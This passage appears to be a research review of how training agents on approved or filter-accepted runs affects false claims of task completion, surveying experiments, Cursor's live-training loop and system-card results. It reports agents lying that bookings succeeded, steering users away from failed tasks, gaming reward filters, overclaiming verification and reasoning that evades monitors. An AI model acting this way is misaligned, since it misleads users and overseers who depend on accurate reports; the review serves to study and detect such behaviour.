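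A single value of q can be misleading when tasks differ widely in difficulty. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) calculates how the share of wrong answers among accepted ones depends on the model's ability, assuming that the verifier accepts every correct answer. If the verifier also accepts 10% of wrong answers, wrong answers make up about 1% of those accepted on problems the model solves 90% of the time, and 47% on problems it solves 10% of the time. Accepted failures therefore come disproportionately from hard tasks. Advani, however, found higher false-success rates on easier tasks, where agents claimed completion after little exploration.

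Combining easy and hard tasks can make q appear amplified. Suppose that an agent fails 100 easy tasks and reports 80 of those failures as successes, and fails 100 hard tasks and reports 20 as successes. A filter keeps 60% of the easy failures and 20% of the hard ones, regardless of what the agent reported. q rises from 50% in the original runs to 65% in the kept data, although it is still 80% on easy tasks and 20% on hard ones. A successor that can distinguish easy tasks from hard ones would report its failures on each kind at the same rates as before. A developer can avoid this mistake by comparing a_F with a_H on tasks of similar difficulty.

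The acceptance rates may also change. Suppose that half of the false successes are convincing and pass the filter 90% of the time, while the others pass 30% of the time. On average 60% pass, as in the example. But three-quarters of those that pass are convincing, and if the successor reproduces that mixture, a_F rises to 75% in the next round. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports a more extreme shift in reinforcement learning. When a verifier wrongly accepted errors on one side of the correct answer, training raised the share of wrong answers it accepted to nearly 100%. The effect of a verifier's systematic errors depended largely on how common the wrongly accepted behaviour was at the start, so the verifier's average error rate alone did not predict the effect well.

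Companies may also train on traces from other companies' models. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) extends the theory to models that train on each other's outputs. More selection by users always brings an isolated model closer to what those users prefer, but it can have the opposite effect when models interact. An agent's q could likewise rise because the added traces came from a less honest agent, even if the filter treated both kinds of failure equally.

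Penalising rejected runs has different effects from discarding them. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, compared the two on programming problems. When rejected runs were discarded, withholding three-quarters of the correct solutions to each problem made no measurable difference, as long as the total number of examples stayed the same. Replacing a quarter of the examples with wrong solutions lowered the success rate on new problems by 1.58 percentage points. They then used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at one task, and marked a quarter of the correct solutions as wrong, which trained the model away from solutions that worked. The model's attempts then averaged 0.608 when scored by an accurate verifier, compared with 0.696 after training with accurate rewards.

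Discarding honest failures can do harm. Zhou and colleagues could withhold correct solutions because many others taught the same thing, but a true success can't replace an example of admitting failure. Penalising honest failures could do more harm than discarding them, as in the earlier example of four attempts at one task.

The strength of the effect also depends on a different quantity under GRPO. Rad and colleagues show that the share of bad answers grows whenever the verifier accepts them more often than good ones. The speed depends on the difference between the two acceptance rates, adjusted for how much the rewards vary, and not on their ratio. For a task that the agent always fails, the good answer is an honest admission. In the worked example, the verifier accepts 60% of false claims and 10% of admissions, so false claims take over. The stricter filter described earlier accepts 10%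 and 1%. It amplifies false claims more under imitation, because the ratio is ten instead of six, but under GRPO, starting from the same q of 50%, false claims initially grow only a little over a third as fast as in the worked example.

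## Experiments that train on approved or wrongly accepted runs

To test these predictions directly, researchers would have to train several generations of an agent, each on the previous generation's accepted sessions, and measure q in every generation. No published experiment appears to have done this. Some come close, but most of those either used a filter that made no mistakes or did not count false claims. Kongsilp's simulations of nightly training, for example, did not track false claims.

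### Five generations with an exact filter

Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, trained five successive generations of a small language model, Qwen3 4B, on 1,000 planning puzzles in each of three domains: rearranging stacks of blocks, directing rovers on Mars, and Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes around a grid. A program checked every plan, and the researchers discarded traces with invalid plans. For each puzzle, they kept the trace with the shortest valid plan that any generation so far had found, then fine-tuned the model on the traces they kept.

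In the blocks domain, the average number of puzzles solved rose from 52 to 154. When the researchers trained on every trace, the average reached only 79, although the fifth generation then had 4,017 training traces instead of 356. They tested each generation on the same puzzles that had supplied its training data, which may have raised the scores. But later generations also found much longer plans than the original model did, so they had learned more than the plans that model could already produce.

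The filter admitted no failed plans, so it is the perfect filter described earlier. The models became more capable, but nobody measured whether they became more likely to present a failed plan as valid.

Corrêa and colleagues also prove that imitating accepted traces is a form of reinforcement learning. Suppose the model produces N traces and the filter accepts N₊ of them. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, takes the gradient of each trace's log-probability, which is the direction that makes the trace more probable. It multiplies each gradient by the trace's reward and averages the results. If an accepted trace earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, the rejected traces drop out, which leaves

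(N₊/N) × (average gradient over the accepted traces).

Supervised fine-tuning on the accepted traces uses the same average without the factor N₊/N, so it moves the model in the same direction. The filter therefore acts as a reward function, even if nobody designed it as one. Corrêa and colleagues warn that this hidden reward could work against a model's safety training, and that a checker's biases might accumulate over generations. Their checker had no such bias, so the experiment doesn't test either warning.

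The proof also makes reinforcement learning experiments relevant to the loop, although most of them penalise rejected runs as well as rewarding accepted ones.

### A booking agent trained on approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence that training on approval can produce false claims of success. In one of its tasks, a user asks an agent to book a flight, a hotel, a restaurant table or event tickets. A typical user wants three tickets to the musical *Hamilton* for a parents' anniversary. The agent asks for the details and calls the booking tool, which returns a database error. The user sees the agent's messages but not the tool call or the error.

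The tool always fails, so every conversation is a failed run, and q for this task is the share of conversations in which the agent says the booking went through.

The agent was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and another copy of the same model played the user and rated the agent's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers trained the agent with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only single responses marked good or bad. In each round, they marked the top sixteenth of conversations as good and the bottom sixteenth as bad, trained on both groups, and collected new conversations with the updated model. They continued until the ratings stopped rising.

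Llama-3-8B-Instruct had been through safety training, and at first it had almost no problems on this task. But users tended to give it poor ratings when it mentioned the error, and it learned not to. Sometimes it told users that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations it acted as if it had never called the tool, for example by asking for more details, or it tried to talk the user out of booking. Across the four kinds of task in the study, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued.

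This is the deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues' theory predicts when an evaluator can't see a failure. It also supports the third link in the argument, because the same kind of model reported its failures differently after training on approved conversations.

#### Imitation without penalties

KTO does more than an acceptance filter, because it also trains the model away from the lowest-rated conversations, which would include many honest reports of the error. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues used a version of expert iteration that fine-tuned the model only on the best conversations, which is much closer to what the engineer in the opening example does. They report similar results, but switched to KTO because expert iteration was slower and less reliable. They give no separate rates of lying for expert iteration.

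Selecting only the top sixteenth of conversations can change a model quickly. Suppose, with numbers that are illustrative and not from the study, that the original model lies in 2% of its conversations and users always rate those highest. Out of 1,600 conversations, 32 contain a lie. The filter keeps 100, including all 32, so 32% of the training conversations contain a lie. If the next model lies at that rate, 512 of its 1,600 conversations contain a lie, and such conversations fill all 100 places in the next round. A company that keeps most of its sessions would select much less strongly, so its model would change more slowly.

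#### Adding a judge

Williams and colleagues then tried to remove harmful conversations from the training data with a judge, GPT-4o-mini. For the booking task, the judge could see the tool calls. Its instructions even stated that the user could not see them, and gave hiding an error as an example of deception. The researchers tried four versions:

- a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour
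- a longer list of principles
- a harm score from 1 to 5, which removed any conversation that scored above 2
- the general instruction again, but with the rejected conversations used as negative examples instead of discarded

None of the four was clearly best across all the tasks. In the booking task, filtering could stop the model from learning to lie about the booking, but the model then learned to steer the user away from making one. In one case it asked whether the user was sure about going to New York in this weather. The user still didn't find out about the error. The judge often missed this behaviour, and problems remained common among the booking conversations it approved.

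The three-class model doesn't cover such conversations, because the agent neither claims success nor admits failure. If a filter removes every false success but users still dislike honest reports, q can fall to zero while fewer users learn that their booking failed. To tell whether a filter has made an agent more honest, a developer would need to count honest failures as well as false successes.

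#### How far the behaviour spreads

Deception also spread between tasks. In another of the study's tasks, users ask whether they should try something risky, such as gambling or skipping their medication. A model trained only on that task consistently lied about bookings when tested on the booking task. A filter that rewards pleasing answers in one kind of session might therefore increase false claims in another, even if the training data contains no false claims of success.

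Smyth and colleagues cite a related 2025 result by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which a model that had learned to exploit flaws in its rewards on coding tasks also behaved badly in other ways. Ordinary safety training corrected its behaviour in chat-like tests, but not in tests where it acted as an agent.

Williams and colleagues found a similar gap. Training on user feedback often had little effect on standard measures of flattery and toxic language, even when the models had become harmful. In simulated therapy conversations, mixing up to 75% safety data into the training improved the test scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. A company that relies on general safety tests before release could therefore miss a change in how its agent reports failure.

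A model can also learn to treat users differently. In the therapy conversations, the researchers made only 2% of users reward harmful advice. The model learned to give that advice to those users and behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else. It could learn to tell the two groups apart even when they differed only in favourite colour. Nobody has tested whether this happens with completion claims, but if an agent learned to overclaim only to people who rarely check its work, an audit of sessions with careful users would not reveal it.

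#### Weighing the result

Harmful behaviour also increased in three Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, so the effect was not limited to Llama. All of these models date from 2024 and are much weaker than the agents that companies now sell. A stronger model might retain its safety training better, or it might learn faster what users reward.

The booking task makes deception unusually easy to learn because the tool never works, the user can't check the booking, and the rating comes before anyone arrives at the theatre. In ordinary use, most bookings would succeed, and some users would come back to complain. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much beyond its level in conversations of one or two turns. Sessions with coding agents are usually far longer than ten turns.

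The users were also simulated. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year that found a similar effect with human evaluators. Training on human feedback made models better at convincing people that wrong answers to factual and coding questions were right.

### Training on verified successes

Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, found that a model's completion claims became more accurate after training on successful runs. They fine-tuned Nemotron-3.5, a 120-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA, on 1,590 runs by a stronger model. They kept only runs that passed a strict check for their type of task. A bug fix, for example, had to pass the tests that the bug had broken without breaking any others.

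The training changed the model very little. In the parts that the researchers trained, the released weights differed from the original ones by only about 0.003%. The model learned to imitate only the teacher's actions, such as tool calls and the command that submits the work, which made up less than 6% of the text. A penalty kept its reasoning close to the original model's.

Changes this small can disappear when software rounds the new weights for storage. Sandha and colleagues therefore rounded the weights at every step of training, so the model learned from the weights users would run. Their control used the same data and training objective but rounded the weights only at the end, and it lost most of the benefit. This comparison shows the effect of the timing of the rounding, not of the choice of traces.

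They tested all three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. The table gives the average number of tasks per run, over three runs of the original model and four of each of the other two. The last row, q, is calculated from the rows above.

| Outcome | Original model | Control | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 56.3 | 56.5 | 61.5 |
| Declared complete but failed | 23.7 | 25.3 | 19.8 |
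| Ended without a completion claim | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Ran out of time | 7.7 | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Claim precision | 69.7% | 68.5% | 75.5% |
| q | 72% | 78% | 72% |

The released model made about four fewer false claims per run, but it also failed about five fewer tasks. If the original model's q had applied to the remaining failures, there would have been 20.0 false claims, almost the same as the 19.8 that the released model made. Its claims became more accurate because it did better work, and it was no more likely to admit a failure. Smyth and colleagues argue that a study of training has to compare final reports with full traces, because otherwise an agent that has only become more capable can appear more honest.

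Claude Opus 5.5, acting as a judge, looked for nine kinds of fault in runs on 58 of the tasks. It found that the original model declared the task complete with a requirement visibly unmet in 35% of its failed runs, and the released model did so in 37%. The released model repeated failed steps less often, but it checked its work about as often as the original, even though 79% of the submissions in its training data came after a test run.

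These results count against the idea that training on successes alone must make an agent less honest about its failures, but not very heavily, because the training was so light and q had little room to rise. Excluding runs that reached the time limit, the original model already declared about 95% of its failures complete. The released model declared about 98% complete, but this difference depends on a handful of runs. The control's q was higher, at 78%, mostly because one or two more runs per test ended in a false claim instead of running out of time, which could easily be chance.

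The experiment also left out the most important step in the loop, since Sandha and colleagues selected the runs with tests rather than users' reactions or the agent's own reports, and the runs came from another model. Their result suggests what training on well-checked successes might do, but it can't show what happens when false successes pass the filter.

### Wrong patches that pass the tests

Two other experiments trained agents with rewards that sometimes accepted failed work. Both measured whether wrongly accepted work became more common, but not what the agents reported.

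*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied SWE-Gym, a collection of real software problems for training coding agents. An agent proposes a patch (a change to the code) and earns a reward if the patch passes hidden tests. Some wrong patches pass. One patch to the data library pandas passed every test but ignored a setting that users could choose.

The researchers counted a passing patch as wrong only if two language models judged it incorrect and a program then demonstrated the fault. By this standard, 26.1% of the distinct passing patches from the original model, Qwen3.5-9B, were wrong. Another 37.3% remained uncertain, so the true share may be considerably higher.

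They then trained the model with GRPO on 512 tasks and wrote new tests for 143 of them. They left the new tests out of the reward and used them afterwards to check the patches for those 143 tasks that had passed during training. About 19% of these patches failed the new tests, and that share stayed about the same throughout training.

The odds formula would predict a stable share here. A wrong patch that passes the tests earns the same reward as a correct one, so selection should not change the ratio between them. Training neither amplified nor removed the fault. A model that learns to pass the tests more often also produces more wrong patches that pass, unless something else reduces their share.

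Even including the new tests in the reward made little difference. The model's average reward on the 143 tasks fell by about 13 percentage points, but most of this drop came from stricter marking. To estimate the effect on the model itself, the researchers applied the new tests to patches from the earlier training. In the two pairs of runs compared, the model trained with the new tests passed them 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points more often. Its scores on two sets of unfamiliar tasks did not detectably change.

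The new tests caught only about a quarter of the wrong patches in a sample, so the model still earned rewards for most wrong patches. Training also lasted only 80 steps. Zhang and colleagues note that another 2026 study, Arctic-SWE, found an improvement after strengthening the tests for a much larger set of tasks, though it ran each experiment only once.

Their study gives stronger evidence that wrongly rejected work can harm a model. Among the original tasks that Qwen3.5-9B never solved, 74% had a test that rejected correct solutions, often because it required something the problem description never mentioned. In one of these tasks, 30 of 40 attempts met the description's requirements but received no reward, and the only rewarded attempt did more than the description required. When Zhang and colleagues repaired or removed the faulty tasks, the trained models scored 2.4 and 2.7 percentage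 points higher on the two sets of unfamiliar tasks. If a test rejects correct solutions, an agent that truthfully reports a fix receives no more reward than one that falsely reports it, so training does not favor the true report.

### Purchases that succeed only in simulation

In *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026) found a large rise in wrongly accepted runs when they trained a shopping agent inside a simulated version of WebShop, an online shop for testing agents. The simulator was a language model that predicted the page after each action and, at the end, judged whether the agent had bought the right product with every option the user wanted. The researchers could then repeat the agent's actions in the real WebShop to check whether the purchase met the requirements.

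They call a purchase that passes in the simulator but fails in the program a false success. The error comes from the simulator, not the agent, so a false success is closer to a failed run that a bad acceptance filter wrongly approves.

After 30 rounds of training in the simulator, the agent made 37 wrongly accepted purchases in 1,024 attempts. After 75 rounds, it made 131 on the same tasks. The simulator wrongly rejected only 8 to 12 correct purchases throughout. The agent also became better at shopping, so some of the increase might reflect more purchases being accepted overall. But on a separate set of 200 tasks in the real program, its success rate rose only from 29.5% to about 45%, judging by tests at rounds 60 and 90. If it succeeded about as often in the 1,024 attempts, wrongly accepted purchases grew from roughly 11% of all accepted purchases to roughly 22%.

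This differs from SWE-Gym, where the share of wrong patches stayed stable. The simulator's mistakes may have followed patterns that the agent could learn, which would have raised the acceptance rate of failures during training. Mao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

#### Which errors affect training

Mao and colleagues also measured how much each kind of wrong label changed what the agent learned. GRPO compared eight attempts at each task, so one wrong label could change the weights of all eight. They corrected the labels, recalculated the weights and took the average change as the error in the training signal. Across nine versions of the agent, correcting only the wrongly accepted purchases removed 72.2% to 89.5% of this error, while correcting only the wrongly rejected ones removed 9.2% to 25.4%. Much of the difference arose because wrongly accepted purchases were 2.9 to 10.9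 times as common as wrongly rejected ones.

To see whether the errors affected performance, the researchers continued training from the same version of the agent with different corrections, each applied to half of the groups of attempts. After 75 more rounds, the agent succeeded on 45.0% of the test tasks without corrections, 52.5% when they corrected the wrongly rejected purchases, and 60.5% when they corrected the wrongly accepted ones. Correcting both kinds gave only 55.0%. There is no obvious reason why fixing more errors should help less, so differences of a few points between these single runs may be due to chance.

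The runs also used an altered simulator, which based its predictions on the real program's record of earlier steps. An agent that trained in the ordinary simulator without corrections reached 56.5%. The advantage of correcting wrongly accepted purchases is much smaller when compared with that result.

Wrongly rejected runs are sometimes a bigger problem than wrongly accepted ones. In ALFWorld, where agents carry out household tasks described in text, the simulator rejected 97 successful runs and accepted 45 failed ones.

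An error also has no effect under GRPO if every attempt receives the same wrong label. If the agent fails a task eight times and the grader accepts all eight, each attempt's reward equals the group's average, so each gets a weight of zero. Fine-tuning on accepted traces would instead add all eight failures to the training data as successes, and could therefore spread a false claim that the agent makes on every attempt.

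### The evidence side by side

The table includes Kongsilp's simulations of nightly training because they also selected runs by approval. Only the experiments on the booking task and on Terminal-Bench report what happened to completion claims.

| Study | What selected or rewarded the runs | Training method | Completion claims measured? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kongsilp | Simulated users' reactions | Nightly fine-tuning on selected attempts | No | Models did worse when more of the selected attempts were failures |
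| Corrêa and colleagues | An exact checker | Fine-tuning over five generations | No | Ability rose; effect on q unknown |
| Williams and colleagues, booking task | A simulated user's approval | KTO | Yes | False claims increased |
| Williams and colleagues, preliminary experiments | A simulated user's approval | Fine-tuning on the best conversations only | No separate rates | Similar results, but slower and less reliable |
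| Williams and colleagues, with a judge | Approval, after a judge removed harmful conversations | KTO | Yes | Lying could stop, but the agent steered users away from booking |
| Sandha and colleagues | Strict checks on a stronger model's runs | One light round of fine-tuning | Yes | Claim precision rose; q stayed about the same |
| Zhang and colleagues | Tests that accepted some wrong patches | GRPO | No | The share of wrong patches among those that passed stayed about the same |
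| Mao and colleagues | A simulator that accepted some failed purchases | GRPO | No | Wrongly accepted purchases more than tripled |

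## Whether successive deployed models overclaim more

The best-documented example of training a deployed model on live use is Cursor's Composer. Jackson and colleagues describe how the company turns its users' sessions into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor calls this "real-time RL" and first used it on Tab, its code-completion model.

Each cycle starts with software in the editor that records how users respond to the current version of the model. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions, converts the responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it if it finds no significant decline. The company trains on real sessions because users are harder to simulate than computers. Because the cycles are short, the model learns almost entirely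 from its own recent behaviour, which reduces the risk of reinforcing a habit beyond the point where it helps.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by comparing how users responded to different versions. Agent edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Cursor's post doesn't give the starting rates.

Either better work or more convincing reports could explain both changes in user behaviour. If users had been sending 150 dissatisfied follow-ups per 1,000 sessions, and the 3.13% is a relative change, there would be about five fewer. Composer might have completed five more tasks, or it might have failed at the same tasks and persuaded five more users that it had succeeded. Those five users would probably keep the edits too. Faster replies may also have made people more patient. Cursor published no rate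 of false claims, so we can't tell from its results which explanation is right.

### Two tricks that Composer learned

Cursor at first discarded sessions with invalid tool calls, and Composer began making such calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The invalid calls spread even though they never earned a reward. Suppose a success counts as +1, a failure counts as −1, and Composer fails four out of five tasks of a certain kind. An ordinary attempt then averages −0.6, so training makes ordinary attempts less probable. Sessions with invalid calls never reach training, so nothing makes those calls less probable, and they gain the probability that ordinary attempts lose.

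Composer's other trick was to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask some questions, for example when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never gave it a reason to stop asking. Without intervention, its editing rate would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward.

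These cases show that a model in a live training loop can learn how a data filter works, including which sessions it discards. They don't show that Composer learned to make false claims, because an invalid tool call is not a statement about the work and a clarifying question leaves the task openly unfinished. Both tricks also change something a company can easily count, whereas counting false claims requires comparing the agent's reports with what it did.

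### Whether users would expose false claims

In response to worries about such tricks, Cursor argues that real users expose them. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but people trying to get work done are less forgiving, so each attempt to exploit the reward serves as a bug report.

This argument is reasonable for failures that users notice. Even so, it was Cursor's monitoring that caught the clarifying questions, which users could plainly see. False claims are harder for users to catch. A developer who wrongly believes that the agent converted all twenty tests has no reason to complain, so the session is rewarded as a good one. Composer also receives most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which is too early for many faults to appear.

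Cursor expects longer background tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That should help when users test the result, but if they read only the agent's final message, a longer task means they accept more work without checking it.

The speed of the loop could also hide a gradual change. If, for illustration, every version raised the odds of a false report by 1%, a q of 50% would rise to 50.2% in one step, and a comparison with the previous version would almost certainly miss it. After about 70 versions, or about two weeks at one version every five hours, the odds would have doubled and q would be 67%. Roe and colleagues found that traits can grow when a developer keeps updating the same model, so this kind of slow drift is worth checking for.

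### Complaints over fifteen months

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* covers a longer period, from February 2025 to April 2026, and counts the problems that developers objected to. These episodes became less common, with the fitted line falling by about 12 episodes per 100 user messages over the period. The share of episodes involving inaccurate self-reporting rose, as did the share in which the agent broke an explicit instruction. The shares for faulty code, wrong diagnoses and unrequested work fell.

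False reports can make up a rising share of a falling total without becoming more frequent. If the total halves, the share has to double to keep the number of false reports constant. The study's figures also suggest one way the share could rise without any agent changing its behaviour. Agents in code editors and agents on the command line differ in both the total and the share, and command-line sessions became more common towards the end of the period. The last column of the table multiplies the first two, and the bottom two rows combine the two kinds of tool in assumed proportions.

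| Source of user messages | Episodes per 1,000 messages | Share with inaccurate self-reporting | Self-reporting episodes per 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code editors | 132 | 20.4% | 27 |
| Command line | 51 | 26.7% | 14 |
| 90% editors, 10% command line | 124 | 20.6% | 26 |
| 30% editors, 70% command line | 75 | 23.3% | 18 |

Moving from the third row to the fourth raises the share from 20.6% to 23.3%, while the rate falls by almost a third.

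When the researchers analysed the two kinds of tool separately, the share of inaccurate self-reporting rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant. Part of the combined rise may therefore have come from the move to the command line. It's also possible that both rises were real but too small to detect, since each analysis used only part of the data and the command-line sessions were concentrated in the later months. Broken instructions, by contrast, rose significantly in both.

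The trend also can't be traced to particular models, because most of the logs don't record which model was running. The study counts only the false reports that a developer challenged, so the measured rate would fall if false reports became more convincing.

### What system cards report

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks, published with the model. Cards let readers compare named models on the same test, which the session logs don't allow. The table draws on OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, released together in June 2026. The percentages for coding summaries come from Digital Applied's (2026) review of Anthropic's card. Each row reports a different test, so figures are comparable only within a row.

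| Test | What it counts | Earlier models | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | False claims of completion | GPT-5.3 Codex 10%, GPT-5.4 7% | GPT-5.5 29% |
| Simulated ChatGPT traffic | Misrepresented completion of work | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol, about 30% lower |
| Coding tasks chosen to provoke deception | Misleading final messages | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra, about a quarter of the rate |
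| Broken search tool | Final messages that don't admit the problem | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra, about a tenth of the rate |
| Summaries of flawed coding sessions | Failures left out | Sonnet 4.6 65.2%, Opus 4.8 3.7% | Fable 5 4.6% |
| Requests that need a missing tool | Invented tool results | Opus 4.7 11%, Opus 4.8 5% | Mythos 5 13% |

The impossible coding task that Apollo Research ran comes closest to measuring q. No model can complete it, so every run is a failure. The share of these failures reported as successes rose from 7% to 29%, the clearest increase in any of these cards. But this is only one task, and Apollo saw no deceptive actions from GPT-5.5 in its other tests of covert behaviour.

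OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol are mixed. The company took real ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write the next reply, and found less misrepresentation of completed work than with GPT-5.5. The comparison used a lenient threshold for significance and didn't correct for testing many categories at once. In a similar simulation of OpenAI employees' coding sessions, severe misbehaviour of all kinds became more common. In one internal case, the model overclaimed by editing a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not, and the script had just assigned the expected answer.

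GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both tests of honest reporting. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out its usual instructions against it, so the ratios may not hold in ordinary use. The difference was smaller in a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, where low-severity flags fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%. OpenAI usually classes overclaimed success as low severity, but these flags also cover other kinds of misbehaviour.

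Anthropic's summary test shows the largest improvement. The company took transcripts of coding sessions with obvious failures, such as failing tests or missing features, and asked each model to summarise the work as if it were its own. Some requests were neutral, and others congratulated the model on a great job. Anthropic chose transcripts in which the model being trained at the time had gone on to mislead the user. Earlier Claude models left out the failures more than half the time, while the newest ones did so about one time in twenty. The transcripts are shorter than the production sessions in which similar failures occur, but Anthropic expects the models to rank in the same order there.

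The improvement was uneven. Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 on the summaries and invented tool results more often, which Anthropic links to a general tendency to attempt an answer instead of declining. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), the card also documents failures from 886 internal sessions, including skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and guesses presented as facts. A collection of failures can't show whether such failures had become more common.

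Anthropic reports that the next version, Mythos 5.1, is less honest under pressure than Anthropic's other recent models. That finding concerns system prompts that ask the model to assert something false, and an agent can resist such instructions but still misreport its own work. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 and slightly worse than Opus 5 on a broader automated assessment of behaviour.

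The cards show one sharp rise in false completion claims, several large falls and some partial reversals, rather than a steady rise. If accepted sessions are pushing the rate up at these companies, other changes in training have at times outweighed that effect. For example, OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes throughout training, including in how it grades runs during reinforcement learning.

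### Other explanations for a trend

Even a steady rise in overclaiming could have several causes other than training on accepted sessions. Reinforcement learning with weak graders could cause a rise at a company that never trains on its users' sessions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* suggests that current rewards may favour working code and messages that sound complete, because honest reporting is harder to measure. Anthropic's summary test offers some support for this, since the misleading summaries behind the test arose during training.

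Rewards meant to encourage thoroughness can also encourage false claims. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes penalizing the model, during training in simulated coding environments, for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. If such a penalty checked only whether each item was ticked, the model could avoid it by ticking items it hadn't done. Composer learns from both simulated tasks and live use, so a rise in its false claims could come from either.

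OpenAI suspects that persistence explains part of the increase in severe misbehaviour with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model keeps going longer at the highest reasoning settings, and instructions that stress persistence can make the problem worse.

Harder tasks can raise the number of false claims without any change in q, because an agent that fails more often has more failures to misreport. This can't explain GPT-5.5's result on the impossible task, which every model was certain to fail.

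Longer runs have a similar effect because they contain more claims. If each claim has an independent 2% chance of being false, a session with 10 claims has an 18% chance of containing a false one, and a session with 40 claims has a 55% chance. Long runs may also lead agents to stop early. In one case from the Mythos 5 card, the user asked the model to search a collection of papers exhaustively. The model made one tool call, reported that no relevant papers existed and stopped. Output from an experimental tool that translates a model's internal activity into words suggested that the model associated the situation with running out of tokens, although it had 2.43 million left. Anthropic warns that this tool can produce false descriptions.

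A change in how misbehaviour is measured can create an apparent trend by itself. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, a stricter definition of deception cut the measured rate on the impossible coding task from 57% to 2.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card puts severe misbehaviour in internal coding sessions at 0.01%, and its Astra card puts it at 0.135% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI changed both its monitoring and the sessions it sampled between the two, so the more than thirteenfold difference doesn't establish that severe misbehaviour rose in one generation.

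Detection can get worse as well as better. In the coding simulation, OpenAI's monitor identifies misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to contain incriminating information. Some of the fall in low-severity flags could therefore be due to the monitor missing misbehaviour. This affects the coding deception test less, because that test looks at the final message.

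Newer models may also behave better because they recognise that they are being tested. Astra's reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded those tasks, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags, so test awareness visible in the reasoning doesn't explain that difference. In Apollo's separate tests, up to half of the samples included explicit suspicion from Astra that it was being tested, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

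Cursor is unusually well placed to separate these causes because it produces many versions of one model in quick succession. It could give the same impossible tasks to each version and to a copy that had stopped learning from live sessions, keeping task length and the method of detecting false claims constant. If the gap in false claims between the two kept widening, that would point to training on live sessions as the cause.

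## Ways to keep false claims out of training data

A company that finds the trace with the deleted test can drop the trace, correct the closing message, leave that message out of training, or use it as an example of what the next model should not write. It can also change the reward so that false reports no longer increase it. Most of these methods depend on recognising the false claim.

### Comparing the report with the trace

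Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a tool that runs on GPT-6 Astra and checks a work report claim by claim. It takes the report and the trace up to that point, picks out the claims that the trace can confirm or refute, and returns a verdict on each, with the evidence. It is given nothing from after the report, so it can't rely on a user's complaint.

They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 reports that they had annotated by hand. As a baseline, they gave GPT-6 Astra the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

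| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Flagged claims that were unfaithful | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Faithful claims left alone | 97.8% | 95.8% |
| Average F1 over both classes | 0.93 | 0.80 |

In one report, an agent claimed to have added "infinite scroll", but its code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught this false claim, which the baseline missed. FaithDetector also raised some false alarms. For example, it rejected a claim that an installation command had created a file because the agent had not checked for the file afterwards, although the command normally creates it.

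This accuracy would be enough to stop q from rising in the earlier worked example, where the filter accepted 60% of false successes and 10% of honest failures, raising q from 50% to 86%. The company could also reject every trace in which FaithDetector flags a claim. The test reports contained about six claims each. If FaithDetector's errors are independent, about 87% of fully accurate reports would pass, along with about 12% of reports with one false claim. The two filters together would accept about 7% of false successes and 9% of honest failures, and q in the kept data would be 44%.

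That estimate is probably optimistic. False reports that pass the first filter are likely to be the more convincing ones, so the detector may miss more of them. Yang and colleagues also warn that training against an imperfect detector may teach agents to evade it.

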